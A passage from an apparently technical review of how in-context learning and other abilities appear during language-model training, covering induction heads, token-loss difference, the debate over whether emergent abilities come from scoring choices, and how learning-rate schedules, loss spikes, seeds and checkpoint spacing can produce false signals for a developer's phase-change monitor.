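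Function-vector heads developed anyway and were still necessary for tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. They therefore do not require a sharp induction transition. A weaker version of the first reading remains possible, because the intervention did not completely remove induction-like attention. But six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the altered model lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model, so the remaining induction-like attention was mostly not a working copy mechanism. The main comparison used one run of each kind, and two extra seeds trained on different hardware showed similar trends.

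These runs also showed that few-shot accuracy can partly reflect copying. In many tasks with few possible answers, the right answer appears among the examples, so a model can copy it. On 34 tasks, the ordinary model scored 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that did not contain the answer, the ordinary model dropped to 15.1%, while the altered one scored 22.1%. Copying could therefore explain part of the early rise in few-shot accuracy that occurs when induction heads appear.

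### Why token-loss difference stays near 0.4 nats

Olsson and colleagues were puzzled that token-loss difference stayed at about 0.4 nats after the phase change, regardless of model size. Larger and longer-trained models are much better at few-shot tasks, so a measure of in-context learning should presumably have kept rising.

Part of the explanation is that the measure subtracts one loss from another, so any improvement that lowers both equally cancels out. Suppose the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens are 3.2 and 2.8 at one checkpoint, and 2.7 and 2.3 at a later one. The model now gives the correct token about 1.65 times as much probability at both positions, but the difference between the losses is still 0.4.

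The larger 2022 models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, the loss fell by a similar amount in models of all sizes. Choosing other positions to compare made little difference. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models have learned more about the world and so depend less on information from the text. They also warned that the same 0.4-nat drop in loss is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so new mechanisms could be forming while the score stays flat.

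Later measurements support that warning. Kapl and colleagues tracked their three 3-billion-parameter models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. Performance rose during training, but token-loss difference fell because predictions near the 50th token improved more than those near the 500th. A developer who used token-loss difference to measure in-context learning would have concluded that the models were getting worse at it.

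The group's ablations suggest why function-vector heads have so little effect on the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They removed 9% of the heads and measured the increase in loss at every position. For induction heads, the increase kept growing with distance into the text. For function-vector heads, it grew over the first few tokens and then largely levelled off, so removing them raised the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens by similar amounts and hardly changed the difference. Many few-shot prompts are also short. Ten pairs of single words can take up fewer than 100 tokens, so better learning from such prompts may show up near the start of a text.

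The well-known sudden rise in token-loss difference appears to come from copying. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only positions where the model could not find the answer by copying. Even the ordinary model showed no sudden shift on those positions. The altered model's token-loss difference across all positions worsened during training, even as it learned few-shot tasks.

A developer can therefore use the token-loss difference to detect the first transition, but a flat reading afterwards is not evidence that in-context learning has stopped developing. Plotting the two losses separately would show improvements that the subtraction hides. Each loss would still be an average over many kinds of text, so it would tend to smooth out small transitions, as the overall loss does.

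### Sudden copying and gradual translation

Two studies looked more closely at which parts of in-context learning appear suddenly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained their own models on a billion tokens of web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each, most of them from early in training. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested the public Pythia checkpoints on several kinds of task, with 1,000 prompts for each. In a copying task, a string of random tokens appeared twice and the model had to complete the second copy. In another, the model translated single words after a few examples. In a third, the capitals of two countries were switched and the model had to name one of the new ones.

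Their results differ by task, and Xu's vary by model for another kind of head, which attends mainly to the first token whatever the text contains (an attention sink):

| What the researchers measured | Models | How it grew | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction-head attention and copying | GPT-2-style, 50 to 350 million parameters | Suddenly | Aoyama and colleagues |
| Accuracy at copying random tokens | Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion | Suddenly, between steps 512 and 1,000 | Niu and colleagues |
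| Accuracy at translating words | Pythia | Gradually, until late in training | Niu and colleagues |
| Accuracy with switched capitals | Pythia | Irregularly, with large fluctuations | Niu and colleagues |
| Share of heads that are attention sinks | Pythia 1B and OLMoE | Gradually | Xu |
| Share of heads that are attention sinks | OLMo 1B | Suddenly | Xu |

In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the log probability of the correct token also jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, after declining for a while, so the jump in copying is not just a result of counting only exact answers. Niu and colleagues point out that, with no checkpoints between those steps, a quick but continuous rise could look abrupt. Aoyama and colleagues had more closely spaced checkpoints early in training and still saw an abrupt change, at least in smaller models.

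The Pythia models learned to copy common tokens before rare ones. The gap between the two was largest around step 1,000 and shrank to a stable level by about step 20,000, but never closed. The training step at which copying seems to emerge therefore depends on which tokens a researcher tests.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning develops predictably, and present this as evidence against the worry that dangerous abilities could appear without warning. Their evidence for predictability is a curve relating each model's best translation accuracy to its size. Such a curve might help a developer estimate how well a larger model will translate, but it doesn't predict the step at which a mechanism will form within one training run. Slow growth in translation ability is also weak evidence about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

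Aoyama and colleagues did find a way to predict timing, for induction heads only. With *B* sequences in each batch and *C* tokens in each sequence, the heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

updates to the weights. Model size made no significant difference. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed onset, measured in tokens, across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about step 390, which is consistent with copying becoming measurable by step 1,000.

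The formula works less well outside the conditions used to fit it. The small models in the 2022 study processed about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The formula predicts an onset after roughly 0.4 billion tokens for these models, but their phase change began at a billion or later. Their sequences were longer than any in the fit, and the learning rate was warming up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the formation of the heads.

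If a developer can predict the induction transition before training starts, an alarm at the predicted time provides little new information. An alarm at another time would be more interesting. But induction heads can form suddenly or gradually in the same architecture, depending on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the training text. When Aoyama and colleagues selected text with fewer repeated pairs, the heads started to form at about the same point, but their scores rose more slowly and ended lower. No induction heads formed when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter.

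### Heads that change after the first transition

In OLMo 1B, attention sinks went from 7% of heads to 70% between two adjacent checkpoints in Xu's sample. Those checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's entire training run, so the share could have risen steadily between them. The data do show that sinks became common long after induction heads had formed. In the two newer models, sinks took 10 to 20 times as many tokens to become common as induction heads took to form.

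Xu also tracked which heads belonged to the induction circuit at ten checkpoints per model. About two thirds of the heads in the final circuit already met the criterion within the first 0.3–2% of training, and the rest joined later. Many other heads met it early but later dropped out. Of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both.

Removing groups of heads showed that only some of the heads whose induction scores had fallen below the threshold had stopped contributing to copying. These had turned into attention sinks. Others had begun to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the model still needed them to complete repeated patterns. A developer who tracked only induction scores would have counted both groups as lost.

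## Jumps created by the choice of score

An accuracy score can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. This problem is central to a debate about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. That definition compares models of different sizes, whereas a phase-change monitor follows one model through training, but much of the debate is about the arithmetic of scoring, which is the same in both cases.

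### Ten tokens that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported leaps came from the researchers' choice of score. They assumed that the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models get larger. The probability of getting a token right, which equals e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. Suppose a test gives credit only if all *k* tokens of the answer are right. If errors at different positions are independent, and each token is right with probability *p*, then

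exact-match score = p^k

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token (nats) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 adds 47. If a new mechanism formed during the first improvement, a monitor based on exact match would probably miss it at the time. The monitor might then produce a spurious signal during the second, when no new mechanism was forming.

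A small test makes this worse. On 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so a developer might conclude that it can't do the task at all. The model would need about 10,000 questions to get ten right on average.

Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump even when the answer is a single token. If a question has two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score changes from 0 to 1.

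The formula is only a guide, because real errors are not independent. At a per-token accuracy of 0.9, the exact-match score would be 0.9 if all errors fell in the same tenth of the answers, or zero if every answer contained one error. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the formula still reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

### Removing leaps and creating them

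They tested their argument in three ways. The first test used four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were four or five digits long, accuracy appeared to jump as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer, and this score improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model was more accurate than chance.

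In their second test, they surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 main scores showed possible emergent abilities. In a separate hand-labelled list, more than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, though this percentage partly depends on how many tasks used those two scores. In a more direct check on LaMDA, a family of Google models, the leaps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

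For the third test, they deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no reports of sudden new abilities. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, performance appeared to jump. They produced similar jumps in transformers that classified handwritten characters and in convolutional networks that classified digits, by giving credit only when every image in a group was classified correctly.

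The vision experiments show that the choice of score alone can create a jump, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have some genuine emergent abilities.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes a striking jump in three-digit addition, from 1% accuracy with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the formula would give per-digit accuracy as the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. For each doubling in model size, exact-match accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points between the first two models and 19 between the last two, while per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 points and then 13. The acceleration therefore disappears when accuracy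 is measured per digit, although the calculation is rough because some sums have four digits.

### One curve on two time axes

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic time axis can also change how sudden a curve looks. Suppose the loss per token in the ten-token example is inversely proportional to training time, and per-token accuracy reaches 0.5 at step 1,000. The table shows how far each point is from the left edge of two plots, as a percentage of the plot's width. Both plots end at step 100,000, but the linear axis starts at step 0 and the logarithmic axis at step 10.

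| Training step | Exact-match score | Position on linear axis | Position on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,900 | 0.03 | 2% | 57% |
| 3,100 | 0.11 | 3% | 62% |
| 6,600 | 0.35 | 7% | 70% |
| 34,300 | 0.82 | 34% | 88% |

On the linear axis, the score rises steeply near the left edge and then levels off. On the logarithmic axis, it is flat for half the width of the plot before it climbs. A reader of the logarithmic plot could easily conclude that the ability emerged after a long delay.

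A curve's slope on a logarithmic time axis is proportional to its slope on a linear axis multiplied by the number of steps elapsed, so late changes look steeper and early ones shallower. If a score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps, 90% of the gain falls in the last quarter of a logarithmic plot that starts at step 10. A jump between steps 1,000 and 2,000 takes up 1% of the linear plot's width but 7.5% of the logarithmic plot's.

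Critics have suggested that logarithmic axes explain the leaps across model sizes. Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post that one of the paper's spikes, between 7 and 13 billion parameters, remained on a linear axis (Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*). He also argued that logarithmic axes are appropriate because developers usually increase model size by multiples. The transition that Chen and colleagues found in BERT during training also stayed abrupt when they plotted it against the overall size of the weights.

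A developer can fit a curve and report its sharpness as a number instead of judging steepness by eye. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) does this for networks that generalise long after memorising their training data. The number still depends on whether the curve is a function of time or of the logarithm of time.

### Tasks that still jump under other scores

Several replies to Schaeffer and colleagues cite tasks where a continuous score also jumps. The clearest example is transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where Wei found a large kink in the loss itself as models got bigger, so exact-match scoring can't have caused the kink.

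French-to-English translation is a weaker example. Berti and colleagues count its jump as evidence from a continuous score because researchers measured it with BLEU, which gives partial credit for short sequences of words that match a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues had already pointed out that BLEU can change sharply after a small change in the error rate. It can also give zero to a perfect three-word translation, because the translation contains no four-word sequence to match. A score that gives partial credit therefore does not necessarily change in proportion to a model's errors.

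Berti and colleagues also object to token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to judge whether a model calculates reliably, but partial credit is useful for detecting a mechanism. The wrong answer has three correct digits, two of which required a carry, so the model may already have learned part of the procedure.

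They argue that the BIG-Bench survey's automatic test for emergence was too strict. The test divided the total range of scores by the typical gap between neighbouring models and, by their account, counted a result as emergent only if this ratio exceeded 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a ratio of 8.5, despite the obvious jump at the end. This weakens the finding that few scores showed emergence, but it doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from the list labelled by hand.

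Another reply is that all-or-nothing scores often measure what users care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and Wei sees little use in giving partial credit for 37. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a sudden rise in such a score to an athlete suddenly clearing a one-metre hurdle after steadily learning to jump higher. Many reasoning tasks have several hurdles in a row, because one mistake can ruin everything that follows. The post adds that people often don't know how to divide a task into simpler steps until they have solved it, so they may have no smooth score to watch.

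This reply shows that a sudden change in exact-match accuracy can matter in practice, but not whether a new mechanism caused it. In the ten-token example, a developer should track exact match to find out when the model becomes useful, and the loss on each token to find out when it started learning.

### A turning point in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the text used in the main stage of training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores.

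Performance improved from the start on eight of the 12 tests. On the other four, it stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it improved. These four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and two versions of a set of math word problems.

The group then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, which for each question is

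Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

Here ŷⱼ is the probability the model gives to option *j*, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. With four options that are correct equally often, a model that always chooses A with certainty scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, although neither picks the correct option more often than chance. Du and colleagues therefore counted only scores below 0.75 as real improvement. Both continuous scores began to show real improvement at about the same loss as accuracy did.

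They also object to tracking only the loss on the correct option, for a similar reason. A model that has just learned to reply with a letter gives higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect letters. The loss on the correct letter then falls smoothly, even though the model is no better at choosing between them.

Du and colleagues' results show that a threshold can remain even when the score is continuous. Here, a threshold is only a change from flat to rising. Any ability that a model starts to learn partway through training would produce one, and Du and colleagues describe the rise afterwards as gradual. The rise would look even more gradual when plotted against training time than against loss, because the loss falls more slowly as training goes on. A monitor designed to detect a short burst of change could miss it.

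Pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 can mean different things for two models and is not a general alarm level.

The turn on MMLU could also reflect a model learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this by randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and training 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies scored close to zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. The copies also formed separate clusters when measured by their loss on MMLU. With only 5% MMLU, most copies had close to zero accuracy, but they still formed clusters by MMLU loss. The distribution of training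 loss across the copies had only a single smooth peak.

Test format probably doesn't fully explain the turn in MMLU scores that Du and colleagues found. RACE, another of their tests, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, but its scores rose from the start. They suggest that MMLU scores start rising later because the test is harder.

### From model size to training time

Most of this debate compares finished models of different sizes, so only part of it applies to a monitor.

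| Argument | Does it apply to one model over time? |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates late improvements | Yes, because the formula relates two scores for the same model |
| A small test hides early progress | Yes, at every checkpoint |
| Searching many tasks and scores finds some leaps by chance | Yes, and every new checkpoint adds more chances |
| The loss on each token changes smoothly | Only if measurements confirm it |
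| Most leaps in BIG-Bench occur under two scores | Unknown, because the survey did not follow models through training |
| Larger models have abilities that nobody could predict from smaller ones | No, because a monitor compares a model with its own earlier checkpoints |

Chance jumps quickly become a bigger problem as a monitor tracks more scores. If it tracks 20 independent scores, each with a 1% false-alarm rate per checkpoint, at least one will give a false alarm at about 18% of checkpoints.

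Schaeffer and colleagues assume in their model that loss falls smoothly, based on the smooth decline of average loss as models grow. But within a training run, the loss on particular tokens can drop suddenly. In the two-character task described earlier, each answer was a single label and the loss itself fell abruptly, so exact-match scoring could not have created the drop.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for phase changes in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Each test was a single prompt with a one-token answer, such as the next number in a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

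Even this score can make a steady change look sudden. A softmax converts the model's outputs into probabilities, so a token's probability p follows an S-curve as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), increase. If the log-odds rise steadily from −6 to −4, −2, 0 and 2, the probability goes from 0.002 to 0.02, 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. A rise like this could easily fit between two Pythia checkpoints.

Baherwani and colleagues got stronger evidence by inserting attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the missing ability, so the relevant attention patterns must have changed between the checkpoints. Comparing output scores could not have shown this. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result may somewhat overstate how much of the ability those heads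 explain in general.

### When a steady score hides a switch

A smooth score can also hide an abrupt change in mechanism. If two mechanisms give the same answer to 95% of the questions in a test, a complete switch from one to the other can change accuracy by at most five percentage points. In Minegishi and colleagues' two-headed network, accuracy improved smoothly while measurements of the attention patterns changed abruptly.

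In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues found signs of something similar in OLMo 3, a model family with public checkpoints. One of their tests gave a model arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The training loss and results on ordinary benchmarks remained stable.

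An ordinary test can miss these swings because both strategies often give the right answer. For example, a model can label film reviews correctly by using familiar associations or by learning from the examples in the prompt. When the examples had correct labels, accuracy was stable throughout training. When the group reversed those labels, so that only a model that followed the examples could do well, accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

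The researchers also checked whether the scoring method had caused the swings. The swings remained when they used the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, and when they plotted results against the amount of computation. One more training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the swings were not just step-to-step noise.

These differences also affected the results of later training. The group gave the same additional mathematics training to two checkpoints, one that had done well on its tests and one that had done badly. The first then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%.

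Wen and colleagues infer from the model's behaviour that circuits inside it compete, but they did not identify the circuits. Scores on different datasets within the same test tended to rise and fall separately, so the whole model was probably not switching between two modes. If existing circuits were competing, a monitor that reported each recovery as a new mechanism would give spurious signals, even though the jumps were real under every score.

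### What agreement between scores can rule out

If exact-match accuracy, the loss on each token and the log-odds of the right answer all jump between the same two checkpoints, and the test is large enough, then all-or-nothing scoring and the S-shape of the softmax are unlikely causes. In that case, the model's behaviour on those questions has changed quickly.

But these scores come from the same questions, prompts and training run, so one event can move them all. The model may have learned the answer format, a change in the training schedule may have affected it, or one existing mechanism may have gained more influence over the output than another. More scores of the same outputs won't separate these explanations. Different prompts could show whether the model learned the format, and questions to which two strategies give different answers could reveal a switch between them. To find out whether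 a new mechanism has formed, researchers need to look inside the model. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in internal mechanisms.

If all the scores are smooth, a large, sudden change in average performance on those questions is unlikely. Small jumps could still cancel out or overlap, as they can in the average loss. If a model learned each position in the ten-token example suddenly but at a different time, per-token accuracy and token edit distance could both appear to improve steadily. A smooth edit-distance curve is therefore good evidence that exact-match scoring exaggerated a jump, but it doesn't show that the model learned gradually.

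## Jumps created by the training run: schedules, instabilities, seeds and checkpoint spacing

A jump that appears under every score can still come from how the developer ran the training. The learning rate, the optimiser and the order of the data can each bend the loss curve while the model keeps using the mechanisms it already has. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change coincided with the induction bump. A developer who relies on a monitor has to repeat that check after every alarm.

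### Why the loss falls when the learning rate does

The learning rate, η, sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warm-up, and later lower it because large steps make fast progress but keep overshooting.

A model with a single weight θ is enough to show the effect. Let its loss be hθ²/2, where *h* measures how sharply the loss curves, and suppose that the random choice of training data adds noise with variance σ² to the slope at every step. Each update is then

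θ → (1 − ηh)θ − η · noise

The weight soon reaches the best value, zero, on average, but the noise keeps pushing it away. For a small learning rate, the average loss settles at about ησ²/4. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes nine tenths of the remaining loss, even though the weight was already optimal on average.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, measured this effect in language models. In one run they cut the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps, and in another they kept it constant. They compared the losses at points where the two runs' learning rates, summed over all steps so far, were equal, so 3,000 steps after the cut corresponded to 900 steps without it. The cut lowered the loss by up to about 0.09 nats more than the constant rate did, and roughly half of that extra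 drop came in the first 100 steps, according to their fitted curve. By comparison, learning the skill from the earlier example, which is needed on one token in 10,000, would lower the average loss by only 0.0002 nats.

The group turned such measurements into a law that predicts the loss from the schedule:

loss = L₀ + A · S^(−α) − D

D = B · Σ (η_{k−1} − η_k) · [1 − (1 + C · η_k^(−γ) · S_k)^(−β)]

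Here *S* is the sum of all learning rates so far, and S_k is the sum since step *k*. *D* is the total extra reduction from all the cuts, and the other letters are constants to fit. Each cut contributes in proportion to its size, and the term in square brackets makes its effect grow quickly at first and then level off.

Luo and colleagues fitted the constants on three runs for each model size, then predicted the curves for other schedules, including runs three times as long. For models with 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005 nats. A developer could subtract the predicted curve from the real one and look for bends in the difference. That would remove most of the drop from a scheduled cut and leave a change of 0.05 nats visible, but the average error is still about 20 times the 0.0002-nat step.

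The law also applies only after warm-up. In the Pythia models, the best-known phase change, the jump in copying, came before step 1,000, while the learning rate was still rising, so the law does not cover it.

Some schedules contain many such drops. Marin, an open project that documents its training runs, lowered the learning rate of its 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 during the first 200,000 steps. Each of these 20 decays could cause a false alarm. When the project later doubled the length of each decay, the training loss and the loss on held-out web text both fell noticeably during the decays. A drop in held-out loss therefore doesn't rule out the schedule as a cause.

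### Loss spikes and slow divergence

In the one-weight model, training becomes unstable when ηh is greater than 2. The factor 1 − ηh is then below −1, so each update overshoots by more than the last and the loss climbs.

A run can cross this threshold even if nobody changes the learning rate. The Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. When the gradients shrink, the average decays and the effective learning rate rises. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) links seven spikes in a small transformer to this process. Before each spike, the running average decayed at almost exactly the rate set by β₂, which controls how much weight the average gives to past gradients. In a 187-million-parameter language model, lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent.

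After a spike, the loss falls quickly as the model recovers, and a monitor that looks only for steep falls would wrongly flag this as new learning. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter language model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which sometimes lower benchmark scores almost to chance. Benchmark scores could therefore jump as the model recovers from a wide spike. Comparing the model with its state before the spike would show whether it gained anything. Gradients offer another check, since *SPAM* (2025) reports that even small bumps in the loss came with gradients up to 1,000 times their usual size.

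Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that skipping the batches that set off spikes and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next ones, which suggests that particular training examples were not the underlying cause. Spikes also persisted in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, where limiting the size of updates softened them but did not remove them. By step 80,000 they had become unavoidable, and the project switched to an architecture that normalises queries and keys before comparing them. The loss jumped at the switch, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and stopped spiking. This recovery is harder to classify than an ordinary one because the attention heads had to readjust to the new architecture.

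Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. Adam can make the model's logits (its scores before the softmax) drift upwards together. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic. But computers often store logits in a 16-bit format that can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If logits of 0.2 and 0.9 both shift up by 300, they both round to 300, and the two tokens get the same probability.

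The group tested this explanation by changing the precision of the output layer. Models with the lowest precision diverged first, those with mixed precision diverged later, and those with 32-bit precision stayed stable, although their logits grew too. The researchers used unusually high learning rates to make small models diverge, so the experiments establish a cause but not how common it is.

### Changes in the data and the context length

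The training loss is an average over the text the model is processing, so a change in the text can change the loss immediately. Suppose a model's loss is 1 nat on computer code and 3 nats on other text. Raising the share of code from 5% to 15% lowers the average from 2.9 to 2.7 nats without the model learning anything.

Developers also lengthen the context, the stretch of text a model can use at once, partway through training. Loss is often lower at later positions because the model has more preceding text to use. If it averages 2.5 nats over the first 4,096 positions and 2.4 over the next 4,096, doubling the context lowers the reported loss to 2.45. A model that cannot yet handle the new positions may get worse at first and then improve rapidly. Some of that improvement would be real learning, so the developer would need to compare losses at fixed positions on fixed text to separate it from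 the effect of averaging over more positions.

The text can also change when nobody intends it to. Near step 190,000 of Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not move. The planned mixture had not changed. The project traced the shift to its shuffling rule, which found the position of the *x*-th block of data with

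p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where *N* is the number of blocks. The rule uses every block once but can keep related blocks together. With a = 1, for example, it reads them in their original order. The project went back to step 160,000, used a better shuffle and a cleaner set of mathematical texts, and the shift did not recur. Because it changed both at once, the rerun alone does not single out the shuffle, but the steady held-out loss also points to the data.

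Losses on held-out text can also be misleading. When Marin lengthened the decays of its smaller model, the loss rose on several held-out collections, including posts from Reddit and Twitter. Some of these texts always ended in a space, unlike the training texts, and the longer decay made the model more confident that no space would follow. A developer who saw only the losses might have concluded that the model was getting worse at informal language.

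### How well timing agrees between seeds

A random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The largest public comparison of seeds for the Pythia models comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, who trained nine new versions of each of five small models, making ten of each with the originals. They summarised the weights at every checkpoint with a set of statistics and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The table gives the average time of each change of state, in thousands of steps, and the spread between seeds:

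| Parameters | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

For the four smaller sizes, the spread never exceeds 3,500 steps, or about 2.5% of training. For the largest size, it exceeds 20,000 steps for three of the four changes, even though the averages exclude the only two of the 50 runs whose loss spiked. Those two runs also finished with unusually low accuracy.

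These figures show when the weights changed, but not whether they changed suddenly. The researchers fixed the number of states in advance, and a hidden Markov model can divide even a steady drift into five stages. The models' behaviour showed similar timing, with accuracy starting to improve at around step 1,000 across sizes and seeds. But the runs did not learn the same answers. Agreement between seeds on individual questions was about 0.7 at step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

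Some abilities vary much more across seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs that had learned a general method and another of runs that had not. As the models got wider, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

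If the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes, a researcher who trains one model of each size might get two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability needs a model of the third size. With different seeds, the jump could appear at another size. In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared at a smaller size than the size at which most runs succeeded. The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

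This result corrects a claim about model size, but a leap in a single run can still be real, because a run that learns the general method may well have formed a new mechanism. Averaging over seeds can hide such leaps, as averaging over tokens can, so researchers who repeat a run should plot each seed separately.

### What happens between checkpoints

The 160-million-parameter row in the table has a spread of zero because every seed changed state at the same checkpoint. Checkpoints at that stage are 1,000 steps apart, so the actual changes could have been hundreds of steps apart.

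Suppose one mechanism grows steadily from step 1,050 to step 1,450, and another from step 1,550 to step 1,950:

| Step | Strength of first mechanism | Strength of second mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,250 | 50% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,750 | 100% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |

If two mechanisms grow gradually between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with the second starting after the first has finished, a developer who saved the model only at those two steps would see both appear suddenly and at the same time. The developer could not tell which came first, and so could not rule out either as a cause of the other.

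Wide spacing can also hide changes. Testing OLMo 3 only before and after its brief collapse on the arithmetic test would have shown a flat score. Marin kept permanent checkpoints of its 8-billion-parameter model only every 20,000 steps, which early in training meant every 84 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a window that would fall entirely within Marin's first gap and is less than a thirtieth of its length.

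### Controls for each cause

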